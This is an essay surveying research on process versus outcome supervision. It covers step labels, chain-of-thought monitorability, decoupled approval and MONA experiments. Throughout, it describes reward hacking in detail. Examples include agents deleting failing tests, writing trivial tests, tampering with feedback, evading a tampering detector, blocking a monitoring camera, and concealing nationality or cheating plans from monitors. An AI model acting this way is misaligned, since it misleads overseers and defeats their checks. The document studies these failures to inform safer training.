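| **At least one step wrong** | An agent checks whether a shelf will hold 40 books. It states that each book weighs 2 kg, although on average they weigh 0.8 kg, and concludes that a shelf rated for 100 kg is strong enough. | An agent needs disk space. It states that nobody has opened a certain folder for a year, although somebody opened it last week, and deletes the folder without a backup. The owner had been about to delete it anyway. |

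Opening box A is a sound plan that fails by bad luck. The agent described the evidence correctly and the overseer was right to approve, but a label based on the result would mark the choice as a failure. Over a hundred such choices, picking the likelier box would find the diamond about eighty times, so outcome supervision would still teach the agent to pick it. But luck doesn't average out when a company makes a decision only once, or when a plan carries a one-in-ten-thousand risk of disaster that may never show up in training.

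The triangle tests come from a weakness that Farquhar and colleagues deliberately built into one of their experiments. A model grades each test the agent writes, giving 1 point if the input is valid and the expected output is correct, 0.3 if only one of these holds, and 0 otherwise. All ten triangle tests would get full marks, yet a program that answers "yes" to every triangle would pass them. A programmer who needs tests that represent the whole problem would reject the set. Farquhar and colleagues treat this grade as a form of approval, though the grader checks only validity and correctness.

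In the shelf example, the false statement helps make the method acceptable. The assumed load is 80 kg and the real load is 32 kg, so the error leaves a wide margin of safety. A labeler who checks facts must mark the statement about the books as incorrect. If the agent had written "assume that each book weighs 2 kg", the same labeler could have passed it. An engineer would endorse the method with either wording.

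The deleted folder case is the reverse of the diamond case. The agent made a false claim and took a risk nobody would have allowed, but the result was good. A manager who first hears about the deletion from the grateful owner may well approve, but that wouldn't show she would have allowed it the day before.

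## Safety arguments that rest on sound and readable reasoning

Some safety arguments for process supervision don't require a person to endorse methods in advance. Step correctness labels are enough for a judge to catch wrong reasoning behind a right answer. The judge can also keep a model's reasoning within what people understand if she marks down whatever she can't follow. OpenAI's claim that process supervision directly rewards an aligned chain of thought does require endorsement in advance, along with an assumption about the model that labels can't establish.

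### Wrong reasoning behind right answers

The argument for catching trace errors has three premises:

1. A model trained only on results can learn to reach right answers through wrong steps.
2. A judge can recognise a wrong step even when the final answer is right.
3. Training on the judge's labels makes wrong steps rarer.

If all three hold, a model trained on step labels will reach fewer right answers through wrong steps. This doesn't require anyone to approve of a method, but the labels must record whether the step itself is true or follows from what came before. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) proposes a formal definition of step correctness that would defeat the argument. Under its two axioms, a solution made up of correct steps has a right answer, and a solution with any incorrect step has a wrong one. The face-mask solution ended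 with the right number, so its sentence about two days in a day would count as correct. A judge applying this definition could never find a trace error, because every step in a solution with a right answer would count as correct.

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues measured trace errors on GSM8K, a set of school word problems with whole-number answers. They trained several versions of one language model. One version learned only from final answers, apart from five worked examples in its prompt, while another imitated the human-written solutions that come with the problems. Each model wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and the researchers selected one by a vote on the answer or with the help of a reward model. For each model, annotators then checked the steps of 200 solutions that had the right answer.

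| Training of the language model | Selection | Wrong final answers (%) | Trace errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Vote | 23.5 | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitation | Vote | 22.3 | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) |
| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) |
| Five examples, then reinforcement learning with an ORM | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) |
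| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with an ORM | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with a PRM | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) |

The lower figure in brackets counts solutions in which both annotators reported an error, and the higher figure counts those in which at least one did. By either count, the model trained on final answers made more trace errors than the imitating model, though it got about as many answers right. This supports the first premise.

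The support for the third premise is less direct. The imitating model was trained on whole solutions written by people, without step labels. Comparing the PRM with the ORM when both select among the imitating model's solutions is a closer test of step labels. The trace error rates are 3.5 per cent for the PRM and 4.4 per cent for the ORM, or about seven and nine solutions in 200. After reinforcement learning, the PRM has the higher rate, at 3.8 per cent against 3.4 per cent for the ORM. Both differences are small enough that they could easily be due to chance.

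Both reward models cut the imitating model's trace errors from 11.4 per cent to below 5 per cent, so they must have learned something about the quality of steps. In this experiment, outcome labels were about as effective for this as human step labels. That fits the earlier finding that the ORM's predictions agreed with the human step labels more often than with its own outcome labels. The PRM also had little to learn from, with human labels for only 1,560 solutions, and its training started from the finished ORM. In a domain where bad steps improve the measured result, outcome labels would train an ORM to favour those steps, and human step labels might then matter much more.

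Sound steps may also help identify when a system shouldn't answer. When Uesato and colleagues let the imitating model abstain on the 30 per cent of problems where the PRM was least confident, its error rate on the problems it answered fell from 14.1 to 2.7 per cent, a fivefold reduction, compared with threefold for the model trained on final answers. They suspect that a reward model's confidence estimates are more accurate when the steps it reads are reliable, but they didn't test this.

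### Better selection and the alignment tax

Lightman and colleagues used far more step labels and harder problems, and their PRM beat their ORM by 78.2 to 72.4 per cent. But they graded the selected solutions by final answer alone. A solution like the face-mask one would have counted as correct, so the comparison doesn't measure how often a right answer came with wrong reasoning.

The two reward models were also trained on different data. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger, while the PRM's consisted mostly of convincing solutions with wrong answers. For a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues used the large PRM in place of human labelers and trained small reward models on identical solutions. They trained some on the PRM's label for each step, some on its single label for the whole solution, and others on a check of the final answer. The models trained on step labels were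 best at selecting solutions at every amount of data. Those trained on whole-solution labels did noticeably better than those trained on the final-answer check, which labels a solution as correct even when it reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. Reasoning errors therefore matter even to a developer who cares only about right answers, because they give an ORM bad training examples.

The rest of the advantage probably comes from locating the mistake. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step seven, the step labels record six correct steps and one incorrect one, while an outcome label records only that the solution failed. Lightman and colleagues believe this explains the PRM's strong performance. Uesato and colleagues found little difference in final answers, an apparent conflict that Lightman and colleagues attribute to the amount of supervision. Lightman and colleagues' data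 suggest that a few step labels and many outcome labels lead to similar performance, and that step labels do better once there are more of them. The PRM also did better on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, selecting a right answer for 72.9 per cent, compared with 63.8 per cent for the ORM and 61.3 per cent for a majority vote.

From such results Lightman and colleagues conclude that process supervision has a negative alignment tax. An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by choosing a safer method:

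alignment tax = performance of the less safe method − performance of the safer method

The main result gives an alignment tax of 72.4 − 78.2 = −5.8 percentage points. A negative tax would matter because developers under pressure to release the most capable model could adopt the safer method without losing capability. OpenAI's announcement limits the claim to "at least in the math domain".

The subtraction gives an alignment tax only if process supervision is the safer method. The experiment didn't test that, because the model that wrote the solutions never learned from the step labels. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call reinforcement learning on that model a natural next step. A LessWrong commenter fairly objected to OpenAI's announcement that the experiments were about capability and were relevant to safety only by analogy.

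Endorsement in advance could instead carry a positive tax, meaning a loss in measured performance. If five of the developer's 50 tests fail, an agent that deletes those five reaches a pass rate of 100 per cent. An agent limited to methods she endorses might repair three of them and pass 48 of the 50, or 96 per cent. That is a tax of four points on the pass rate, but no tax on how much of her program works. A company comparing the two agents on a public benchmark would see only the four-point loss.

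### Whether results can teach the same thing

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from outcomes doesn't need vastly more data than learning from step rewards, which challenges the idea that step labels make learning fundamentally easier. The extra data needed grows at most as a power of the number of steps, provided the data cover the steps that the trained model will take.

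The term "outcome" in this theorem means the sum of the true rewards for all the steps, and such sums can reveal a good deal. Imagine solutions that combine two of three possible steps, A, B and C, and earn one point for each correct step. If A and B together earn 2 points, A and C earn 1, and B and C earn 1, then C must be the wrong step, although nobody labeled it. Jia and colleagues do the same on a larger scale. They look for step rewards whose sums match the observed totals as closely as possible, and then train on those step rewards. When they use them to estimate how well a trained model performs, the error is at most about

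*H*^(3/2) × √(*C* × log(|*R*|/δ) / *n*)

up to a constant factor. Here *H* is the number of steps in a solution and *n* the number of solutions with known totals. |*R*| is the number of reward functions under consideration, and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. *C* measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the trained model takes some step in some situation and how often the model that supplied the data took it there. Halving the error takes four times as many solutions. If solutions become twice as long, the same guarantee takes eight times as many.

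Coverage is hard to achieve for a language model because its situation at any step normally includes everything it has written so far. The situation before the last step therefore almost identifies the whole solution, and *C* becomes enormous once the trained model writes solutions that were rare in the data. Training on step rewards has the same problem, so the comparison still holds, but neither method has much of a guarantee in this case.

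For trace errors, it matters more that a sum of step rewards contains information that a final-answer check lacks. If each line that is correct in itself earns one point, the face-mask solution earns 2 points out of 3, because only its second line is false, while a flawless solution of the same length earns 3. A final-answer check gives both the same label. The theorem can also cover final-answer checking if only a right final answer earns reward, but training then aims at right answers, and the face-mask solution scores as well as a flawless one.

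Jia and colleagues infer that any performance gap between process and outcome supervision probably comes from the training algorithms. This weakens the case for collecting step labels to make learning more efficient. The safety argument doesn't depend on efficiency, because it concerns solutions that would pass a check of the final answer but fail a check of the steps.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also compares the two kinds of supervision in theory. One learner sees correctness labels for every step, the other sees only the final answer, and both must learn to recognise reasoning that reaches the right answer. The paper's running example is a compliance assistant that takes 12 steps of legal reasoning to reach a regulatory verdict. A learner could meet the paper's standard and still accept a right verdict that rests on two misreadings of the law that cancel out. The comparison therefore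 helps show what it takes to learn to recognise reasoning that reaches right verdicts, but it doesn't address errors within that reasoning.

### Training a model on step scores

When developers train the model that writes the solutions, a step Lightman and colleagues left out, a PRM in practice has to supply most of the scores. The third premise of the argument about trace errors then depends on how well the PRM's scores match human judgements.

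*VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on a PRM's scores can exploit systematic flaws in them without reasoning any better. This can happen even if every human label used to train the PRM is correct. Suppose a developer rewards a solution with the sum of its step scores. Four steps at 0.95 each earn 3.8, and adding ten lines that correctly restate the problem, at 0.99 each, raises the total to 13.7 without improving the solution. Multiplying the scores instead removes the reward for padding, but it favours short solutions, including those that skip steps a reader needs.

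Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, describe PRM scores as often noisy and hard to evaluate. They still don't recommend rewarding only the final answer, because that gives no credit to the correct steps in a partly successful solution. They propose a form of process-supervised reinforcement learning that directs the penalty at the error, so the good beginning of a solution keeps its credit.

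PRMs can also fail on unfamiliar material. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Zheng and colleagues that existing PRMs typically did badly on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, the competition-level collection that Lightman and colleagues used. Language models prompted to criticise each step did better. Newer PRMs may have improved, but a PRM's success at selecting solutions to familiar problems is weak evidence that it will remain reliable after a model has adapted to its scores over a long training run.

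### Keeping reasoning within reach of a reader

A model trained only on results may come to use strategies that people can't follow, simply because they work. Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision makes interpretable reasoning more likely. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A judge gives good labels only to steps she can follow.
2. Training on her labels makes such steps more common.
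3. The model's written reasoning therefore stays understandable to people like her.

A correct step doesn't necessarily satisfy the first premise. A computer algebra program can confirm a step that compresses two pages of working into one line, but its label would record only that the step is correct. A labeler may be unable to check the same line, and her labels support the argument if she is instructed to reject steps she can't verify. Lightman and colleagues partly applied this rule by letting labelers pass a step only if its computations were easy to verify.

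Endorsement in advance also satisfies the premise, since nobody endorses a method without seeing why it should work. But it is a stricter condition than the argument requires. The plan to delete the failing tests is readable, so the developer can refuse it when she reaches the third line. If she only wants to be able to follow the reasoning, she can give the plan the top rating for clarity and still stop the agent.

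Uesato and colleagues observe that process supervision both requires human understanding and encourages it. Developers can train a system to lay out computer chips by measuring power consumption and chip area, without knowing what makes a good layout, but they would need chip design experts to judge the steps. The reasoning then stays readable to those experts, and everyone else has to rely on them. If even the experts can't follow a better method, training on their labels will steer the model away from it.

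There is little direct evidence that step labels keep reasoning readable. Neither Uesato and colleagues nor Lightman and colleagues measured how well people understood the solutions. Uesato and colleagues do report that when they trained the imitating model further on final answers, its trace errors rose from 11.4 to 12.1 per cent while its answers improved. But the rise wasn't statistically significant, and a trace error can be easy to understand. For example, readers can tell that the sentence about two days in a day is false because they understand it.

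### Rewarding an aligned chain of thought

Lightman and colleagues call process supervision "inherently safer" because it rewards an aligned chain of thought directly, where outcome supervision uses results as a proxy for aligned behaviour. They don't define an aligned chain of thought. The natural reading is reasoning that pursues what people want by means they accept. The argument would then be:

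1. A judge gives a chain of thought good labels only if people would accept the method it describes.
2. Training on these labels makes the model write such chains of thought.
3. The chain of thought describes the method the model actually uses.
4. The trained model therefore uses methods people would accept.

Step correctness labels don't satisfy the first premise. They would have approved the test-deleting agent's argument, since every line was true and followed from what came before. To satisfy the premise, the judge has to endorse the method in advance. She also has to label it without knowing the results, or her verdicts could become a proxy for them.

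Lightman and colleagues leave out the third premise, and without it the conclusion covers only what the model writes. In 2022, some months before OpenAI's announcement, Uesato and colleagues had noted that most of a language model's reasoning happens in calculations inside the network, and that the written steps don't necessarily represent it. They add that this caution matters most where a model might deceive. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), a paper from Ought, similarly notes that when a model writes a chain of thought on its way to an answer, "we cannot verify that the reasoning was causally necessary for the final answer".

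The written steps can fail to reflect the model's actual method in two ways. They may be idle, meaning the model would have given the same answer if the steps had been different. Or they may be incomplete, meaning something the model didn't write down influenced what it did. The face-mask solution could be a harmless case of idle steps. Perhaps the model multiplied by two because the question asked about two days, and the strange sentence about two days in a day played no part. Labeling that sentence incorrect would teach the model to write a better one, but it is uncertain whether this would change the calculation.

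The difference is more serious for the test-deleting agent. Its developer might reject a plan justified by "without the failing tests, the pass rate would be 100 per cent" but approve one justified by "these tests check features the program no longer has". If the second justification is false and she doesn't check it, training will reinforce a more convincing excuse, and the agent will still delete the tests.

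Developers can design a system to make the third premise more secure. In Ought's approach, a person divides a task into parts, and separate calls to a language model carry them out. If one call selects randomised trials on iron supplements and the next receives only those trials to summarise, the selection has to affect the summary. A judge who approves of the selection is therefore judging something the system uses. This doesn't make it any easier to verify what happens inside each call.

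Actions need less of this support. When an agent deletes a file, the deletion happens regardless of what the agent wrote about it. A judge who sees a proposed command before the agent runs it doesn't have to wonder whether the command faithfully describes something else. She may still misunderstand its purpose or miss a plan that extends over many commands.

The missing premise also matters less to someone who only wants a good explanation. A pupil learning from a worked solution needs its steps to be correct and readable, even if the model found the answer in some other way. Training on labels for correctness and clarity can produce such solutions, but a developer can't use those labels to establish that an agent's explanation is the reason for its actions.

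### What laboratories now do with the chain of thought

Research since 2025 is mixed on how far people can rely on written reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) see it as a valuable but fragile opportunity. Because some models "think" in human language, a person or another model can read their chains of thought for signs that they intend to misbehave. This method misses some misbehaviour, and developers may lose it through their training choices.

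OpenAI's results are fairly reassuring. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict relevant properties of an agent's behaviour, and finds that reinforcement learning at current scales doesn't appear to reduce it much. Monitorability is a weaker property than the third premise requires, because a monitor can often use a partial or untidy account of an agent's reasoning to predict that the agent will cheat. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that models are poor at deliberately changing their written reasoning, and The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes the same pattern across models from several developers. This is some evidence against skilful disguise, but a model can still leave out what influenced it without trying to hide anything.

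The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is less optimistic. Its tests of models before release indicate that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

Rewarding the chain of thought could itself make the third premise false. If a grader gives a lower reward to reasoning that contains a plan to cheat, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer planning to cheat or by no longer writing the plan down. Both changes earn the same reward, so the reward alone doesn't determine which one training will produce. If the model only stops writing the plan down, its chain of thought looks more aligned than before, and monitors can no longer find the plan there.

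In *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, published earlier in 2026, OpenAI said that it avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning in order to preserve monitorability. It had nevertheless discovered a limited amount of accidental grading that affected released models. It fixed the affected reward signals and found no clear evidence that monitorability had suffered. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with this analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Because the grading was limited and accidental, the finding is only weak evidence about what deliberate grading throughout a training run would do.

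OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, gives early guidelines for the safety documentation that the company thinks developers should produce before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. One guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The stated purpose is to keep models from learning to evade the monitors that read this reasoning. In November, OpenAI added in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

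The guideline is hard to reconcile with the alignment benefit that OpenAI announced in 2023, a chain of thought that humans endorse, because an automated grader without access to the chain of thought can't reward its steps. But the two positions concern different situations. In the mathematics experiments, the solution was both the model's reasoning and the text for the reader, and nobody monitored it for misconduct. Many newer models write a long chain of thought before a separate answer.

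That separation lets a developer follow the guideline and still use process supervision. Judges can label the steps of the worked solution a user will read, or approve an agent's proposals and actions before it carries them out, while the chain of thought is left ungraded for monitors to read. This is close to the version of process-based supervision that Byrnes learned from Karnofsky, in which a system may think unobserved for hours as long as people judge what it proposes to do.

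## Safety arguments that rest on not rewarding results

If a judge rates an agent's proposal before anyone carries it out, the proposal's consequences can't affect her rating. In 2022, Ought gave two reasons for keeping results out of the rating: a system can't gain by gaming a measure of results that its developers don't use, and it can learn tasks whose results nobody can observe. Neither reason depends on what the judge vouches for, so step correctness labels might work as well as advance endorsement for both purposes.

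### Nothing to gain from gaming a result

In their 2022 study of word problems, Uesato and colleagues illustrate gaming with an assistant that deals with the same users again and again. If developers train it on the users' total satisfaction, it may push them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users rate each action separately, a later change in their preferences doesn't affect the reward for the action that caused it. The assistant may still change what people want, but training doesn't reinforce it for doing so. The argument runs:

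1. A step that games a later result pays off only through that result.
2. The reward that training assigns to a step doesn't depend on what the step leads to.
3. Training therefore doesn't reinforce a step for gaming a later result.

This argument does not depend on the judge recognising the trick. A developer who keeps rewarding results has to find and penalise each trick, which works only for those she can detect. Uesato and colleagues, for example, ask how anyone would determine whether a system had influenced its users' preferences.

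Training can reward a step for what it leads to by crediting the step with rewards that arrive later. The optimization horizon is the number of rewards that count towards a step, starting with its own. With a horizon of one, no later rewards count. Ought gives the example of a system that answers questions by searching the web. Developers could train the part that writes search queries on human examples of good queries. WebGPT, an OpenAI system, instead learned to write queries that led to highly rated final answers. If readers rate confident answers highly, such a system could learn to search for one-sided sources.

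Even when later rewards don't count toward a step, the step can affect its own rating. The judge may wait to see the step's results before rating it, or the agent may tamper with the recorded rating.

### Actions that raise their own score

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, addresses this kind of interference, which it calls tampering. It assumes that an agent can influence every channel through which people give it feedback. Suppose an assistant can either answer a customer's question or press a button that adds 10 points to the score its supervisor is about to record. The supervisor gives answering a 1 and pressing the button a −1. If the assistant acts first and receives the score afterwards, answering earns 1 and pressing the button earns −1 + 10 = 9. Training then reinforces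 pressing the button, even though the supervisor judged both actions correctly and no later rewards were counted.

The agent could instead propose an action and wait for its score before acting. Pressing the button would then earn −1, because the agent hasn't pressed it yet. But a supervisor would have to be on hand at every step. Decoupled approval removes the wait. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently, using the same probabilities for both. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other, and training uses only that score. For the assistant, the recorded scores are:

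| Action the agent carries out | Score if it asks about answering | Score if it asks about pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 1 | −1 |
| Presses the button | 11 | 9 |

Whichever action the agent carries out, answering scores two points more than pressing. In general,

recorded score = approval of the action asked about + distortion caused by the action carried out

The distortion changes the score by the same amount whichever action the agent asks about. Because the probabilities of all actions must add up to one, this favours no action on average, and Uesato and colleagues prove that the agent's average update is the same as it would be without the distortion. This holds whatever the score measures, so a supervisor who judged only correctness would get the same protection.

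An experiment tested the idea in a simulated 3D room where an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 point, and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. The simulation stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. An episode counted as tampering if the recorded feedback was ever off by more than 10.

| Training | Episodes with tampering (%) | Average points |
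|---|---|---|
| Q-learning on rewards, long horizon | 78 | 1.0 |
| Q-learning on approval, horizon of one | 26 | 9.5 |
| Q-learning on decoupled approval, horizon of one | 12 | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient on approval, horizon of one | 18 | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient on decoupled approval, horizon of one | 6 | 13.7 |
| Comparison agent that learned from the true rewards | 6 | 14.8 |

Q-learning estimates how good each action is, while policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. With Q-learning, most of the drop in tampering came with the switch from rewards to approval. That switch also shortened the horizon, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Agents trained on ordinary approval tampered when a block lay on their way to the apples, but they made no detours to reach one. Decoupling reduced tampering further with both methods. With the policy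 gradient, it lowered the rate to that of the comparison agent, which had nothing to gain from moving the blocks.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a detector to spot tampering and applied a penalty whenever it fired. The detector had caught every case of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. The agent that trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. It tampered in 84 per cent of episodes, and in 46 per cent of all episodes the tampering didn't set off the detector strongly enough to end the episode. This supports the doubts about penalising tricks one by one.

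In these experiments, a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards gave the approval instead of a person, and each result averages only two training runs. The proof also assumes that the distortion doesn't depend on the action the agent asks about. A message that convinces the supervisor that such messages are good to send would break this assumption, because it raises only its own rating. Uesato and colleagues concede that the assumption is too strong for many real settings. Supervisors may also find it harder to judge an action that the agent never carries out.

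### How MONA shortens the horizon

Decoupling does nothing about credit from later rewards. MONA, or myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, removes that credit. In a task with *n* actions, ordinary reinforcement learning seeks the first action that leads to the highest expected value of

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹*r*ₙ

Here *r*₁ is the reward for the first action, *r*₂ the reward for the second, and so on. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and can make later rewards count for less. MONA sets γ to 0, which leaves only *r*₁, and adds the overseer's approval of the first action. It treats every later action the same way. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer rewards beforehand.

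Farquhar and colleagues aim MONA at multi-step reward hacking, where an agent needs at least two steps to get the high reward. Their Theorem 3.1 describes what an agent could gain by controlling different parts of its situation. In the proof's diagram, where arrows run from causes to effects, an agent has an incentive to control something if a path leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts for the action. When an agent writes tests for its own code, one path leads from writing the tests, through the finished tests, to the reward for passing them. In ordinary training, that reward counts for writing the tests, so the agent has an incentive to make them easy to pass. Under MONA, it counts only for writing the code.

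According to the theorem, an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later situation and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate effect of its action, the immediate reward and the approval. Because this includes approval, a MONA agent can still gain by persuading the overseer that a bad action is good.

The theorem doesn't rule out an agent completing a multi-step hack by accident. Under MONA, the agent that moved five failing tests to an archive folder and later made the test suite skip that folder would get no credit for moving the tests when the pass rate rose. But if it happened to move them to tidy up, skipping the folder the next day would raise the pass rate immediately, and training would reinforce the skipping. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than a search for hacks, because long tricks that look good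 but are bad are hard to find by chance.

### Three experiments with the same rewards

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. Both methods used the same rewards, including those for intermediate steps, and differed only in how far training passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

In the first environment, the agent, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads a Python problem, writes ten tests, and then writes code to pass them. Another copy of the model grades the tests for validity and correctness. The reward for the code is the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for length. The agent was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer to leave more room for training to improve it.

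After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was hacking the reward. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote ten identical tests using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its code passed them by returning the input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorts. Over ten training runs per method, the ordinary agents earned more measured reward than the MONA agents, but their code did worse on good tests that they hadn't written.

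In the second environment, an agent rewrites a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in that text. In the invented data, the applicant's cash flow predicts the rewarded decision 70 per cent of the time, and nationality predicts it every time. A rewarded decision earns 1 point and any other loses 1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent averaged about 0.4 and the ordinary agent scored higher, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise in either agent's text. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same. This shows that nationality had influenced the ordinary agent's decisions despite the monitor.

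The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The designers want only one box delivered, so a camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent can block the camera with one box and then deliver both, for nearly 2 points instead of nearly 1. The approval came from a program that had computed the best way to deliver a single box. With this approval and a horizon of one, the agent delivered one box, but with a long enough horizon it learned to block the camera.

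The experiments show that a judge at every step does not always prevent reward hacking, contrary to a common view of process supervision. In both language-model environments, models given ordinary training hacked the reward even though a judge evaluated the intermediate step. They learned to take steps that satisfied the judge and also set up a higher reward later.

### The arithmetic of trivial tests

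Suppose an agent can write thorough tests or trivial ones. The tests in both sets are correct, so each set scores 1.0. The agent's code passes 60 per cent of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. The table shows how much credit training gives the agent for its choice of tests. In the last two rows, a programmer rates how strongly she endorses the tests as a way of checking the program.

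| Tests and how the judge scores them | Score for the tests | Pass rate of the code | Credit with the full horizon | Credit with a horizon of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough, scored for correctness | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Trivial, scored for correctness | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Thorough, scored for endorsement | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Trivial, scored for endorsement | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

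With correctness scores, the full horizon favours trivial tests by 2.0 to 1.6. A horizon of one gives both choices the same credit, so training does not push the agent towards either. The tests it writes then depend largely on how it behaved before training. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiment, the untrained model's tests were mostly correct but rather narrow.

Endorsement breaks the tie in favour of thorough tests. In this example, it does so even with the full horizon, because the programmer's preference for thorough tests (0.7 points) is larger than what trivial tests gain later (0.4 points). But that depends on the weight of her score. Farquhar and colleagues gave the test score a tenth of the weight of the code reward. With that weight, the thorough tests earn 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69 over the full horizon and the trivial ones earn 0.02 + 1.0 = 1.02, so the trivial tests win again. With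 a horizon of one, the thorough tests still win, by 0.09 to 0.02. Even slight disapproval is enough to discourage the first step of a trick with the shorter horizon, whereas with the full horizon it has to outweigh everything the trick will earn later.

If the programmer doesn't notice that the tests are trivial, she might give both sets 0.9. Training with the full horizon will then reinforce the trivial tests, and training with a horizon of one will again favor neither set.

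### What removed the incentive

The grader's score in the Python experiment was closer to a step correctness label than to endorsement, because it ignored whether the tests covered the whole problem. The loan monitor checked compliance with a single rule. Nobody endorsed the agent's method in either case, yet MONA still removed the incentive to hack. This suggests that a short horizon and a label that ignores results are enough to remove that incentive, whether the label marks a step as correct or endorses the method.

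If so, hacking should return when either condition fails. The experiments described so far changed only the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues also tried a short horizon with a label that depended on results. In the loan task, they had a frozen copy of the model, which no longer learned, make the loan decision from each rewritten application. They then used the reward for that decision as the approval score for the rewriting step. Like a rollout label, this score depends on what happens when a model continues from the step.

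| | Result-blind label | Label computed from a result |
|---|---|---|
| **Horizon of one** | MONA: the agent didn't learn the hack | MONA with approval from the frozen model's decisions: hacking returned |
| **Full horizon** | Ordinary training with the same step rewards: the agent hacked | Not part of this comparison |

The agent being trained could no longer coordinate with its own later self, but it learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to decide by nationality. When the researchers changed the nationality in the applications, the decisions changed too. Theorem 3.1 gives no protection here because it assumes that approval doesn't depend on later events, and the frozen model's decision is a later event.

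In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's score by mistake, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still used nationality without openly mentioning it. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The monitor therefore seems to have had little influence on what the agents learned. The experiment does show the effect of the horizon, but it can't show that any kind of label was useful.

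Camera Dropbox allows a more direct test because the researchers could remove approval altogether. Without it, the agent delivered no boxes with a very short horizon but learned the task with a longer one. It also avoided the hack better than an agent with very noisy approval. Approval therefore wasn't necessary to remove the incentive to hack, although the agent needed it to do anything useful at a horizon of one.

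Uesato and colleagues' process-based training in 2022 already came close to meeting both conditions with step correctness labels. It chose each line by its score from a process reward model (PRM), so a line got no credit for the lines that followed. It met the label condition less clearly, because the PRM had started out as an outcome reward model. Developers who instead add up PRM scores over a whole solution and train on the total have process labels but no short horizon.

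### Approval from a trained model

Approval in Camera Dropbox came from a program that encoded exactly what the designers wanted. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced this program with a trained model, which is closer to what a developer could use. Heath first confirmed the original contrast, in which the ordinary agent hacked the reward 91.5 per cent of the time, while the MONA agent never did and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. But these figures come from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released, not from a new full training run, so they aren't an independent replication.

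In Heath's version, one simple classifier estimates the probability that an action belongs to intended behaviour, and another estimates the probability that it belongs to a hack. The approval is the first probability minus the second, so an action given 0.7 and 0.2 has an approval of 0.5. In the best reported run, the agent never hacked the reward but behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time.

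That run lasted 1,536 training steps, against about a million in the original experiment, and most of Heath's settings were run only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything gets no opportunity to hack. Longer training might bring back either the intended behaviour or the hacking. The classifiers also learned from examples of the hack, so a person or program had to recognise it first, but MONA is meant for cases where nobody can. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether trained approval is safe, though it suggests that poor approval can leave an agent able to do very little.

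### What endorsement adds

In Camera Dropbox, an agent gets a penalty of 0.01 for moving a box towards the hole and no reward until the box drops in. An agent with a horizon of one takes only the penalty into account. A step correctness label doesn't help it much, because moving left is no more correct than moving right.

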